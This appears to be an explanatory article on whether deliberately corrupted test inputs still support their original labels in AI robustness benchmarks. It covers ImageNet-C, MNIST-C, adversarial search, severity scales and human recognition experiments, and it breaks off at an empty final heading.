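# Checking that corrupted test inputs can still be understood when measuring AI robustness

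## What does it mean for a corrupted input to keep its label?

Robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model handles imperfect input. A tester takes examples with known correct answers, damages them on purpose, and counts how often the model still gives the correct answer. The damage can be noise or blur in a photograph, typos in a sentence, traffic sounds behind a recorded voice, or an irrelevant passage among the documents given to a language model. Testers need these damaged examples because they cannot tell from a model's accuracy on clean data how well it will handle fog, poor sensors and careless typing in use.

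Counting a model's correct answers on corrupted inputs is fair only while each input still supports its known answer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) shows a photograph of a frog under five strengths of impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors leave in an image. With a few specks the frog is still obvious, and a model that answers "toaster" has made a mistake. If the noise increased until every pixel was random, the picture would contain no evidence of a frog. A model that then failed to answer "frog" would have done nothing wrong, but its count of correct answers would still go down.

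The same is true of sentences, but a typo can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose a model reads "The patient is not feverish and slept well" and must decide whether the patient has a fever. The answer is still no if the sentence becomes "The pateint is not feverish and slept wlel", but "Tge zqtvrnk ob nwx fjbupqsh" is unreadable and so has no answer. Changing a single letter can also produce "The patient is now feverish and slept well", which is fluent but changes the answer to yes. To avoid this, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) puts typos into 5, 10 or 20% of the longer content words but never changes "not", "no", "never" or "without".

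### The terms and the assumption behind them

A **corruption** is a change that a tester deliberately makes to a test input, intending to leave the correct answer unchanged. Its **severity level** is a preset strength, often numbered 1 to 5. **Robust accuracy** is the share of corrupted inputs for which the model gives the original label. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as an average, over corruptions c and test inputs x, of how often the model gives the corrupted x its original label y.

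**Label preservation** means that the original correct answer is still correct for the corrupted input. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) requires the true answer to stay correct under every change in a set. For text, *Brittlebench* (2026) requires that an edit neither change the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it.

The usual formal statement of this idea comes from statistics. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of artificially distorted photographs, describes its test as a shift in which P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, remains the same. P(X) changes because the test contains pictures unlike those in training.

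P(Y|X) is a rule for assigning labels to inputs, and keeping that rule fixed does not by itself justify copying the label y from x to c(x), as the tester does. If a corruption turns a handwritten 3 into a shape that everybody reads as a 5, the unchanged rule gives "five", but the test still counts "three" as correct. The score therefore relies on the more specific assumption that the rule gives c(x) the same label as x for every input and corruption in the test.

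*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes that rule explicit with a labelling oracle O, which maps any input to its true label, or to a "garbage class" if it has none. In practice, a panel of people stands in for the oracle. The corrupted input keeps its label if O(c(x)) = O(x). If O(c(x)) is the garbage class, the input is **ambiguous** because it no longer shows a clear answer. If O(c(x)) is a different real class, the input is **deceptive** because it clearly shows a wrong answer. Both terms come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which applies them to altered photographs. The random-noise frog is ambiguous. "Now feverish" is deceptive, as is a digit that Tramèr and colleagues turned from a 3 into a 5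 by changing only 20 pixels.

An oracle gives one verdict per input, but images become unrecognisable by degrees. People's accuracy on partly covered images stays high under mild and moderate covering, then drops steeply towards guessing. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) builds this into training by making the target label less certain as the change gets stronger. For covered patches, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lowers the certainty of the true class in proportion to the square of the covered share. With ten classes and half the image covered, the target falls from 100% to 77.5%. This formula is a modelling choice, but it shows that a line between valid and invalid is a threshold somebody picked. In what follows, a **valid input** is therefore one that still supports its original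 label *under a stated check*.

### Four properties that come apart

Studies often confuse four properties of a corrupted input: its label is still correct, people can make out its content, it retains enough information for some decoder to recover the label, and it looks natural. Simple cases show that an input can have one of these properties without another.

| Damaged input | Original label still correct? | Can people make out the content? | Could some decoder recover the label? | Looks natural? |
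|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever sentence with "not" mistyped as "now" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fever sentence, encrypted | Yes | No | Yes, with the key | No |
| Frog photograph with stickers pasted around the frog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frog photographed through dense fog | True of the scene, but the picture does not support it | No | No | Yes |

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that encrypting a text does not change the Shannon mutual information between the text and its label, because the measure allows unlimited computation, including decryption. Encryption does change how much information a particular family of models can use, a quantity that *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines. A claim that a corrupted input keeps enough information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what must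 recover the label. In a **solvability check**, this is a model that researchers train on the corruption itself, so the check can show that the label is recoverable without showing that a person could recover it.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs until the objects dissolved into coloured noise, yet the classifier still assigned the original labels with a confidence of about 1.0. A decoder therefore plainly exists for these images. The evidence that people can't recognise the objects is weaker, since it rests on computer stand-ins and a pilot with five participants. Borji also made the images by changing them step by step to lower the classifier's error on the original label, so some of what the classifier detects may be a signal added by the procedure rather than a remnant of the original object.

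Naturalness is the loosest of the four. Li and colleagues chose their distortions because such pictures are rare even in huge web collections, but they still intend the labels to hold. *TestifAI* (2026) tests models under combinations of corruptions and uses distance from the undamaged data as a proxy for validity. The paper also cautions that an input with high total severity can still be valid, since bad weather and sensor faults do occur together.

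In the fog row, the label remains true in the sense that the photographer did photograph a frog, but a model sees only the picture. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* uses this difference in a control condition that removes the image region containing the evidence. The original scene is unchanged, but a model that relied on that evidence should now favor the right answer less. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about video, makes two separate measurements. Three annotators first decide whether a corrupted clip and its question are still well-posed, which gives **answerability**. Among the answerable items only, the benchmark then counts how often the majority answer matches the original one. For its single corruptions, the rates were 98.5 to 100% and 99.5 to 100% respectively, so the two measurements hardly differed there, though they could differ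 more elsewhere.

### When the right answer moves

Some changes alter the correct answer in a way that a tester can calculate. In object detection, a model draws an upright box around each object, and rotating the photograph changes the correct boxes. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, show that a tester who knows an object's shape can find the new box exactly by rotating the shape and drawing the tightest upright box around it. Most datasets store only the old box, which is not enough to determine the new one. For example, a square with sides of 10 and a circle with a diameter of 10 have the same box, but after a turn of 45 degrees the square needs a box about 14.1 wide and the circle still needs one of 10. The common practice of rotating the old box and drawing an upright box around the result would give the circle a label with twice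 the correct area.

Crowd counting raises the same issue. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) applies 23 corruptions to crowd photographs. Sixteen leave every annotation in place. The other seven crop, warp or cover the scene, so Hasan and Peng lower the correct count to exclude heads that are no longer visible. Otherwise, a model that correctly counted the visible people would appear to have missed some.

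Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, explains that a tester can compare the model's answer on a corrupted input with the original true class, the model's own answer before the corruption, or the true class of the corrupted input. The third option handles label changes properly, but it is the hardest to use because the new true class is usually unavailable, so Liu uses the original one. Most robustness tests do the same, which works as long as the corruption has not changed the label.

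### What invalid inputs do to a score

Let q be the share of corrupted inputs that are invalid. Every corrupted input is either valid or invalid, so the chance of a scored success is the chance of drawing a valid input times the success rate there, plus the chance of drawing an invalid one times the success rate there:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on valid inputs + q × accuracy on invalid inputs

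Suppose that 20% of the inputs are invalid, and that the model gives the original label on 90% of the valid inputs and 10% of the invalid ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The model fails on only 10% of the valid inputs, but a reader who sees 74% will conclude that corruption makes it fail about a quarter of the time. Of the 26 points lost, 18 come from invalid inputs, which have either no correct label or a different one from the original.

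Knowing the fraction of invalid inputs, q, is not enough to recover a model's accuracy on the valid ones. If the model scores 74% and q = 0.2, its accuracy on valid inputs could be anywhere from 67.5% (if it matched the old label on every invalid input) to 92.5% (if it never did). How often it matches the old label depends on why the inputs are invalid. On ambiguous inputs, its score should be near chance. On deceptive inputs, a model that classifies them as people do should score close to zero, because the old labels are wrong.

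This can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20% of the test inputs are deceptive. Model A is right on 90% of the valid inputs and gives the visible answer on every deceptive one, so it scores 72%. Model B is right on 85% of the valid inputs but gives the old label on half of the deceptive ones, so it scores 78%. B scores higher because it fails to respond to changes that should have altered its answer. Tramèr and colleagues found real classifiers with this fault, including one with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

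### Random corruption and worst-case search

So far, the tester has corrupted inputs without looking at the model. Research on adversarial examples, inputs built to make a model fail, instead uses **worst-case search**, in which the tester tries many changes to one input and keeps one that causes a failure. Robust accuracy then has a stricter meaning. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it as the share of test images for which no permitted change makes the model fail. Permitted changes are usually small. Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, let no pixel change by more than 8/255 of its range. Such a limit is meant to protect the label, but it does not check whether the label still fits the changed image.

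Searching for variants that a model gets wrong can make a rare flaw, such as an invalid input, common in the test. Imagine that 1% of the permitted variants of each image are invalid. A random test draws one variant per image, so q is 0.01 and the score can be off by at most one percentage point. A search that tries 100 independent variants of an image has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of finding at least one invalid variant. The search also tends to select the invalid variants it finds, because a model is likely to stop answering "frog" when the image no longer shows a frog.

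A flawless model would correctly name whatever is visible and never return the old label for an invalid input. It would score 99% on the random test but only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, on the search, despite making no errors.

Assuming independence is a simplification. Invalid variants probably cluster on images that were already borderline, which would lower the 63%. Real attacks follow the model's weaknesses instead of drawing at random, which could raise the figure considerably if the model responds to images roughly as people do. In practice, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that their best classifier got wrong to be invalid. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats a measured robust accuracy as an upper bound, since somebody may yet find a stronger attack. That is correct for the full set of permitted changes, but robust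 accuracy on valid inputs alone can be higher than the measured figure, because some of the attack's successes should not have counted.

### Damage that is too mild

A tester could preserve the labels by corrupting inputs only lightly, but the score would then overstate the model's robustness. Suppose a model scores 95% at severity 1 and 55% at severity 3, while people can still identify nearly every input at severity 3. A test that stops at severity 1 would make the model look robust. For this reason, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against the strength of the change; a score at one fixed strength is a single point on that curve.

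Li and colleagues ran into a version of the problem when recent models got similar scores on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's older benchmark. Web-scale training data already contain plenty of blur and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity more than robustness. They responded by varying severity from a level where performance is nearly perfect to one where either people or a reference model perform at chance. If people are at chance, they can no longer recognise the inputs, and the claim that P(Y|X) still holds must depend on some other decoder being able to recover the label.

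Tramèr and colleagues describe both errors by the size of the smallest change that gives an input a different true class. If the test's limit is below that size, a model can pass and still be fooled by larger changes that leave the true class unchanged. A limit above that size penalizes models for responding to changes that do alter the class. The size differs from input to input, so no single limit suits a whole dataset. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that building one that always ranks same-class inputs as closer than other-class inputs is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

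## How did the standard image benchmarks decide how much corruption to apply?

ImageNet-C, the most widely copied image benchmark, applies one set of corruption limits to a whole dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 types of corruption to each validation photograph in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 object classes. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies.

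Each level applies the same corruption settings, such as the amount of noise, to every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich added some random variation within a level, so that no two images share a fog cloud, but the settings don't depend on what the picture shows.

They used several levels because real corruption varies in strength. They describe the levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing" and count that range as an advantage because it makes the test comprehensive. They don't say how they ruled out a level at which the photograph no longer shows its object.

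Neither the main text nor the appendices report a test in which people labelled ImageNet-C images. The paper instead argues from general experience that snow, blur and pixelation don't confuse people, who also cope easily with new Instagram filters. It cites earlier experiments that compared people with networks on noisy and blurred pictures, but those did not use ImageNet-C's images or corruption levels. Its conclusion that supposedly superhuman classifiers are "decidedly subhuman" therefore compares measured model errors with assumed human performance. The assumption is probably safe at level 1, but much less obviously so at level 5. Later work has sometimes repeated it as fact. For example, *MoireDB* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training image classifiers, states that people can still identify images with this kind of corruption with high accuracy.

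### Dividing by a baseline model

Hendrycks and Dietterich did notice that some corruptions hide more than others. They write that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does, and they treat this as a difference in difficulty, which the scoring should even out. Their Corruption Error for a model f on a corruption c adds up the model's error rates E over the five severity levels s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

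CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean Corruption Error is the average Corruption Error over the 15 corruptions, usually reported as a percentage. AlexNet's error rate averages 81.9% on fog and 56.5% on brightness. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has raw error rates of about 54% and 32%. Dividing these by AlexNet's error rates gives Corruption Errors of 66% and 57%, which are closer together, as intended.

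Dividing by AlexNet's error does not remove the effect of invalid inputs. Suppose a fifth of the fogged images show no object, and AlexNet and a newer model both fail on all of them. On the rest, AlexNet is wrong 80% of the time and the newer model 40%, so the newer model makes half as many errors. Its Corruption Error is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.52 / 0.84, or about 62%. The unreadable images add the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which makes the newer model look closer to AlexNet than it is.

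### The same setting, different damage

Two photographs corrupted with the same setting get the same severity number, even if one stays clear and the other becomes unreadable. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a corruption adds 0.4 to every pixel and caps the result at 1. In a dark photograph, a coat at 0.1 against a wall at 0.3 moves to 0.5 against 0.7. The difference is still 0.2, and the coat may even be easier to see. In a bright photograph, a white dog at 0.7 on snow at 0.9 would move to 1.1 and 1.3, but the cap turns both into 1, so no person or model can find the dog's outline in those pixels.

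The effect of blur depends on object size in a similar way. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a small benchmark from two authors at a high school, tests detectors for missing people in drone photographs. It scales motion blur to the size of the frame, so the highest level smears the image over 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in another. Most people in both datasets occupy boxes with areas between 32² and 96² pixels. The same severity level therefore smears people in the first dataset over more than their typical width and people in the second over much less. Hasan and Peng deal with this in their crowd-counting benchmark by setting blur length relative to the median spacing between neighbouring heads in each image.

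The same severity level also doesn't mean the same amount of damage for every corruption. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. One of their measures was LPIPS, a learned score that rises as two images look less alike. Changed colour saturation, one of four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C, averaged 0.337 at level 5, about the same as Gaussian noise at level 1 (0.329). Elastic distortion scored lower at level 5 (0.404) than at level 1 (0.424). Becker and colleagues caution that these scores describe the strength of a distortion and not the difficulty of the task, so they don't show which images are still valid.

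### MNIST-C: a human criterion, checked by eye

Mu and Gilmer (2019) explicitly required corrupted images to stay recognizable to people in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark built from MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, following four principles. Each corruption should lower the accuracy of models, preserve the meaning of the image and be realistic, and the set as a whole should be broad. For preserving meaning, they call it "critical" that the label a person perceives stays the same.

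They picked one severity for each corruption instead of five, making it strong enough to expose the weaknesses of convolutional networks (then the standard kind of image classifier) while leaving the digit intact. They checked that the digits were intact by "thorough visual inspection", and printed a random sample of the images that a simple network got wrong. They do not report how many people looked, how many images they examined, or how often a digit was hard to read. The true digit is printed next to each sample image, which makes a doubtful shape easier to accept than it would be without the label.

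Looking at the errors is still an efficient check, because an invalid image lowers a model's score only when the model fails to give the old label. The simple network's error rate rose from 0.78% on clean digits to an average of 8.79% across the corruptions, and Mu and Gilmer found that a majority of its errors were on images that a person could easily classify. Taken at face value, this means that hard-to-read digits account for less than half of the errors, or under 4.4 percentage points, and that most of the drop in accuracy is real model failure. But "a majority" is imprecise, and digits that people would also struggle with could still account for anything up to those 4.4 points.

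### What later users do with the hardest levels

Researchers who reuse ImageNet-C's severity levels disagree about the highest, level 5. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) studies methods that remove a concept from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It uses ImageNet-C because the dataset supplies matched pairs of images with and without a known concept, in this case the corruption. It leaves out level 5 on the grounds that the damage often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical.

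The decision to drop level 5 rests on the authors' own inspection, illustrated with fog, frost and Gaussian noise at every level. They don't count how many objects disappear. The precaution is sensible but crude, because it removes the strongest brightness change along with the strongest noise and keeps every corruption at level 4. Becker and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.595 for Gaussian noise at level 4 but only 0.404 for fog at level 5, so the rule can discard an image that looks closer to its original than one it keeps.

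Other papers keep the hardest level or follow a convention that avoids the issue. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses levels 1, 3 and 5 as mild, moderate and severe, citing earlier benchmarks for the scale. Invalid images matter less in that paper because it studies how damage produces ambiguity and disagreement among classifiers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which compares models that outline or locate objects, reports its object-detection results for the common corruptions at severity 3.

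These choices can change a headline figure considerably. A hypothetical model with accuracies of 80, 75, 65, 50 and 30% at levels 1 to 5 would average 60% over all five levels, 67.5% without level 5, 58.3% over levels 1, 3 and 5, and 65% at level 3 alone. Readers cannot tell from these averages whether 60% understates the model's robustness or 67.5% overstates it, because that depends on how many of the level 5 images are still valid.

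### Setting severity by physical measurement or human data

With a physical scale, the reader at least knows what a level means. Vinaykumar and Kamasani require each corruption to have a declared statistic that moves in one direction as severity rises, "rather than chosen by eye". Their three low-light levels reduce exposure by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. Each stop halves the light, so the strongest level leaves 4.5% of the original light. For smoke, they state the optical depth, a measure of how much light the haze blocks. At the top level it is 1.39, so about a quarter of the light from the scene gets through.

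They check the order of the levels using an average over 20 images, so the levels can still be out of order for an individual image. Rain is an exception because they found no usable image statistic for it, so they define its levels by generation settings such as the number of streaks. They chose the levels to span mild to severe conditions but did not fit them to real incidents.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that most of their corruptions change only appearance, so the boxes drawn around people "stay exactly valid". The people are still at those coordinates, but a viewer might not be able to see them at 4.5% of the light. Neither the exposure value nor the image contrast is enough to tell whether a person is still visible. Smoke and dust reached almost the same contrast at their top levels, yet one detector found 39.1% of the people through the smoke and 5.8% through the dust.

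Hasan and Peng set low light by an exposure multiplier and video compression by the encoder's quality setting. For rain and snow, they keep properties such as brightness and colour saturation within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. They then review the rendered images to check that visible evidence still supports each head annotation. This review addresses validity directly. The earlier steps make the damage realistic, but realistic damage can still hide some heads, as real heavy snow does.

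*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate depth and the motion of each pixel between video frames, compared its severity settings with human judgments. It first set the severities by experiment, using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The target was 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise. Participants then saw a clean frame beside three corrupted versions, with scores of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and were asked to pick the one that was clearly damaged but still a plausible scene. Across five corruptions, their choices matched the benchmark's settings 87.14% of the time on average.

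Random choice among three options would agree a third of the time, so the result is well above chance. But the options were far apart, so the result does not show that people would prefer 0.7 to 0.6. More importantly, the participants judged how strong and plausible the damage looked. They did not do the benchmark's task, which would be hard for them because people can't readily report how far each pixel moved. The study supports the claim that the corruption is moderate, but it does not show whether the image retains enough detail to determine the correct answer.

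### Why model failure cannot set the limit

Tuning severity until models fail has a legitimate purpose, since a test that every model passes can't show which models are more robust. Mu and Gilmer tuned severity this way and also checked the images visually. Zaigrajew and colleagues singled out shot and Gaussian noise at level 4 because these consistently reduced accuracy across several models.

A drop in accuracy does not, on its own, show whether the corrupted images are still valid. Suppose a tester raises the severity until a model's accuracy reaches 50%. Every image may still be valid, in which case the model gets half of them wrong and is fragile. Or half the images may be invalid, with the model right on 90% of the valid ones and matching the old label on 10% of the rest, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. That model is fairly robust, but the tuning procedure stops at the same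 accuracy for both.

Selecting individual images by how models respond can increase the share that are unreadable. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Bench-C, a test for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. It applies 19 corruptions at five levels and favours samples on which models' answers vary with severity, provided that they also add to the variety of images and questions. Answers are likely to vary on an image that becomes unreadable at level 5. In an invented example, 10% of the candidates become unreadable, and answers vary on 90% of those and 30% of the others. Selecting the samples with varying answers keeps 9% + 27% = 36% of the candidates. A quarter of these are unreadable, compared with 10% before selection.

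If a model recovers the labels far more often than chance, the information must have survived the corruption. A model's failure is weaker evidence that the information was lost. The simple network in MNIST-C classified only 56.33% of the shifted digits and 67.17% of the digits that an edge-detection filter had reduced to outlines. After further training on each corruption, it reached 99.07% and 99.11% respectively. Mu and Gilmer ran this experiment to warn others against training on the test corruptions, but it also serves as a more precise solvability check than their inspection. In AegisBench, the strongest low-light setting reduced the share of people found to zero for all three detectors. Training on milder darkness raised it to between 6 and 19%, so the images must have retained some trace of at least those people.

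Near-perfect accuracy after training on corrupted images doesn't show that people can still read those images correctly. If people read every corrupted 3 as a 5, and corrupted 5s looked different, a network trained on these images could still learn to answer "three" for the 3s and score 100%.

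## How do researchers test whether people can still recognise corrupted inputs?

To test directly whether people can recognise a corrupted image, researchers usually run a forced-choice experiment. An observer sees one image and must pick a label from a fixed list, even when unsure. **Recognisability** is how often observers pick the correct label. It depends heavily on details such as how long the image stays on screen and how many labels are on the list.

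### A forced-choice experiment, trial by trial

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three image classifiers of the time, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, on photographs from ImageNet. Later robustness studies have built on these experiments. Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very specific (there are over a hundred dog breeds), whereas people asked to name a dog will normally just say "dog". The researchers therefore grouped a subset of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair, knife and clock. They took a network's answer to be the category whose member classes had the highest total probability.

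Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by the photograph for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of random noise for another 200. This patch, called a mask, limits how much the brain can keep processing the image after it disappears. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons and was told to guess if unsure. Observers failed to click in 1.91% of trials on average, and Geirhos and colleagues counted these as wrong answers.

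Each experiment varied one distortion, for example contrast at eight levels from 100% down to 1%, and mixed the levels in random order. The undistorted photographs were the control. If observers misidentify many of these, the cause must be a confusing category, a wrong label or poor attention rather than corruption. In the noise experiment, however, even the zero-noise photographs were greyscale at 30% contrast, so comparing them with the noisy ones measured the effect of noise but not of the lost colour and contrast.

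Before an experiment, observers named all 16 categories aloud or otherwise showed that they knew them, and practised for about ten minutes. During the experiment, nobody saw the same photograph twice, so that someone who had seen a clear picture of an elephant on a road could not later identify a grey smudge on the same road from memory. Repetition can make results hard to interpret. In a follow-up to the contrast experiment, three of the observers viewed the same stimuli again, this time saved in a lossless file format, and scored 2.68% better on average. The improvement may have come from the format, their earlier practice, or both.

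Each person can give only one answer per photograph because of the rule against repeats, so testing a photograph at eight levels takes at least eight people. Geirhos and colleagues instead drew a separate random set of photographs for each observer from a pool of 213,555. Their data therefore show how recognisable photographs are on average at a given noise level, but not whether a particular photograph is still valid.

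The twelve experiments produced 82,880 trials from groups of three to six students, one of whom was an author. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and colour-reversed pictures. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with uniform noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories, while ResNet-152 classified almost everything as "bottle" under strong noise.

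Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks, each on a single distortion. Each network beat the human observers on its own distortion, so an image that people fail to recognise in 200 milliseconds may still contain enough information to identify the object. However, a network trained on one kind of noise was close to chance on another.

### Correcting for guesses

As corruption becomes more severe, accuracy in a forced-choice test falls until it levels off at the guessing rate, because observers must choose a category even when they can't recognise anything. With 16 equally common categories, that rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. An observer who always answers "bottle" would also score 6.25%, because one picture in 16 is a bottle.

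The standard correction assumes that an observer either recognises the image, with probability r, or guesses with success rate g. The expected accuracy is then p = r + (1 − r)g, which rearranges to

r = (p − g) / (1 − g)

With 16 categories and 50% correct, r = (0.5 − 0.0625) / 0.9375, or about 47%. With two categories, the same 50% gives r = 0, because random guessing would do as well. The table applies the correction to invented results from a 16-category test.

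| Severity level | Correct answers | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 15% | 9% |

The correction has little effect at the top of the curve but a large one at the bottom. Testers must still choose what share of a level's images people must recognise for that level to count as valid. With a cut-off of 90%, testing stops at level 2, while a cut-off of 50% would also admit level 3.

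People often have partial information about an image, but the formula assumes that they either recognise it or know nothing about it. Suppose that blur leaves only the outline of a four-legged animal. Four of the 16 categories fit (bear, cat, dog and elephant), so an observer who guesses among them is right 25% of the time. The formula then gives r = 20%, although the observer has not identified any of the animals.

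If people choose the right label less often than they would by guessing, such as only 1% of the time, the image is probably deceptive. Testers need a record of the wrong answers to confirm this, because agreement on one wrong label suggests a deceptive image, while answers spread over many labels suggest an ambiguous one.

Some studies divide by performance on clean images instead of by perfect performance. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. It defines retained ability as (degraded accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance), and picks degradation levels at which the typical model keeps about 75, 50 and 25% of its ability. If people score 90% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones in a 16-category test, this formula gives 52%, whereas dividing by perfect performance gives 47%. The 52% figure better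 measures the effect of the corruption because it leaves out mistakes people would have made anyway, but the 47% figure better measures how many corrupted images people can label.

### How many answers are enough?

If 45 out of 50 people label an image correctly, its measured recognisability is 90%, but another 50 people would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion p from n independent answers, its ends are

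[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 out of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A tester who requires at least 90% recognisability therefore can't tell from these answers whether the image passes. With 50 answers, even 49 correct ones leave the lower end just under 90%, so all 50 must be correct to clear it.

A perfect score on a very small sample is less certain than it looks. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the kind of distortion in a picture, and includes a human baseline in which three annotators labelled 256 images. People scored 100% on Gaussian blur and multiplicative noise, but there were only seven images of the first and five of the second, so the Wilson intervals for those scores start at 65% and 57%. The human scores also leave out images on which no two annotators agreed. Those images were probably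 among the hardest, so excluding them probably raises the scores.

The formula treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. In the noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed five observers 160 images each per noise level, which gave 800 answers per level. If half were correct, the Wilson interval would extend only about 3.5 percentage points either way. That is reasonable for those five students, but five people are too few to show how much the wider population varies. The researchers' graphs sensibly show the full range across observers instead.

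### Choices that change the result

Viewing time depends on the experiment's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues limited it to 200 milliseconds because their networks processed an image in a single forward pass, whereas the brain can send information back and forth for longer. The limit makes the comparison between people and networks fairer, although they cite a critical assessment of this argument. A tester who only wants to know whether the image supports its label has no reason to limit viewing time. People might recognise an image if given ten seconds instead of 200 milliseconds, so the share recognised in a brief display is best read as a lower limit. In their laboratory study, Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds per image and paid bonuses for good scores.

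The list of labels that observers choose from can matter even more. Blur might remove the markings that distinguish two breeds of terrier but leave the animal easily recognisable as a dog. Observers choosing among 16 everyday categories would still answer correctly, but ImageNet-C scores models on 1,000 classes, where the correct answer is the breed. A 16-category experiment therefore cannot show that the breed label is still valid. Correcting for guessing doesn't solve this, because recognising a dog is easier than identifying its breed.

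Testers must also decide whether to report the average score or the best observer's score. Suppose five observers recognise 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90% of the images. The average, 72%, describes what a typical person can do. The best observer's 90% is more relevant for judging whether the images contain enough information for anybody to recognise them. But luck tends to inflate the highest score. If five equally skilled observers each have a true rate of 70% and label 20 images, the highest score will be a little over 80% on average. To avoid this, a tester can choose the best observer on half of the images and report that person's score on the other half.

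A majority vote raises scores as well. If three people each have an independent 70% chance of being right on a two-choice question, the majority is right 78% of the time. So "annotators recognised 78%" and "the average annotator recognised 70%" can describe the same people.

Geirhos and colleagues chose the laboratory over Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, because they could not control display times, screen calibration, viewing angle or sustained attention online. They tested observers in a dark chamber, using a chin rest to keep each person 123 centimetres from the screen. This control matters most for corruptions like low light, where a dim phone screen might hide an object that a good monitor would show. But online experiments can reach far more people (7,718 in one case), and the participants' varied screens may be closer to ordinary use.

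Inattentive participants lower the measured score. If attentive people recognise 95% of the images but 10% of participants click at random among 16 labels, the measured score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 6.25%, or about 86%. Researchers can mix clean images into the test as attention checks, since an attentive person should get nearly all of them right. They should set the passing mark in advance and apply it only to the clean images, because excluding people who do badly on the corrupted images would remove the evidence that those images are hard to recognise.

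Asking "Can you see a dog?" is easier than asking for a label, but it biases people towards saying yes. Suppose observers say yes to 90% of corrupted dog pictures and also to 60% of corrupted pictures without a dog. A tester who showed only the dog pictures would report 90% recognition. Treating the 60% as the guessing rate lowers the estimate to (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75%.

The wording of the question also determines what the answers measure. *DistortBench* asked annotators to identify the distortion, and they correctly identified oversaturated colour only 25% of the time, although the object in such a picture may be obvious. They identified Gaussian blur every time, but that doesn't mean they could recognise what was blurred.

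Showing people the clean original first makes a corrupted image seem clearer than it is. Imagine that 40% of people recognise the bird in a noisy photograph when they see it alone, but 85% say they can make it out after seeing the clean version. The higher figure shows that people can see a bird in the noisy image once they know what to look for. A model under test gets only the noisy image, so the 40% who recognised the bird without help are the fairer standard. *RobustSpring*'s severity study showed participants the clean frame too, so it could not also have served as a recognition test.

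### When both sound and picture are corrupted

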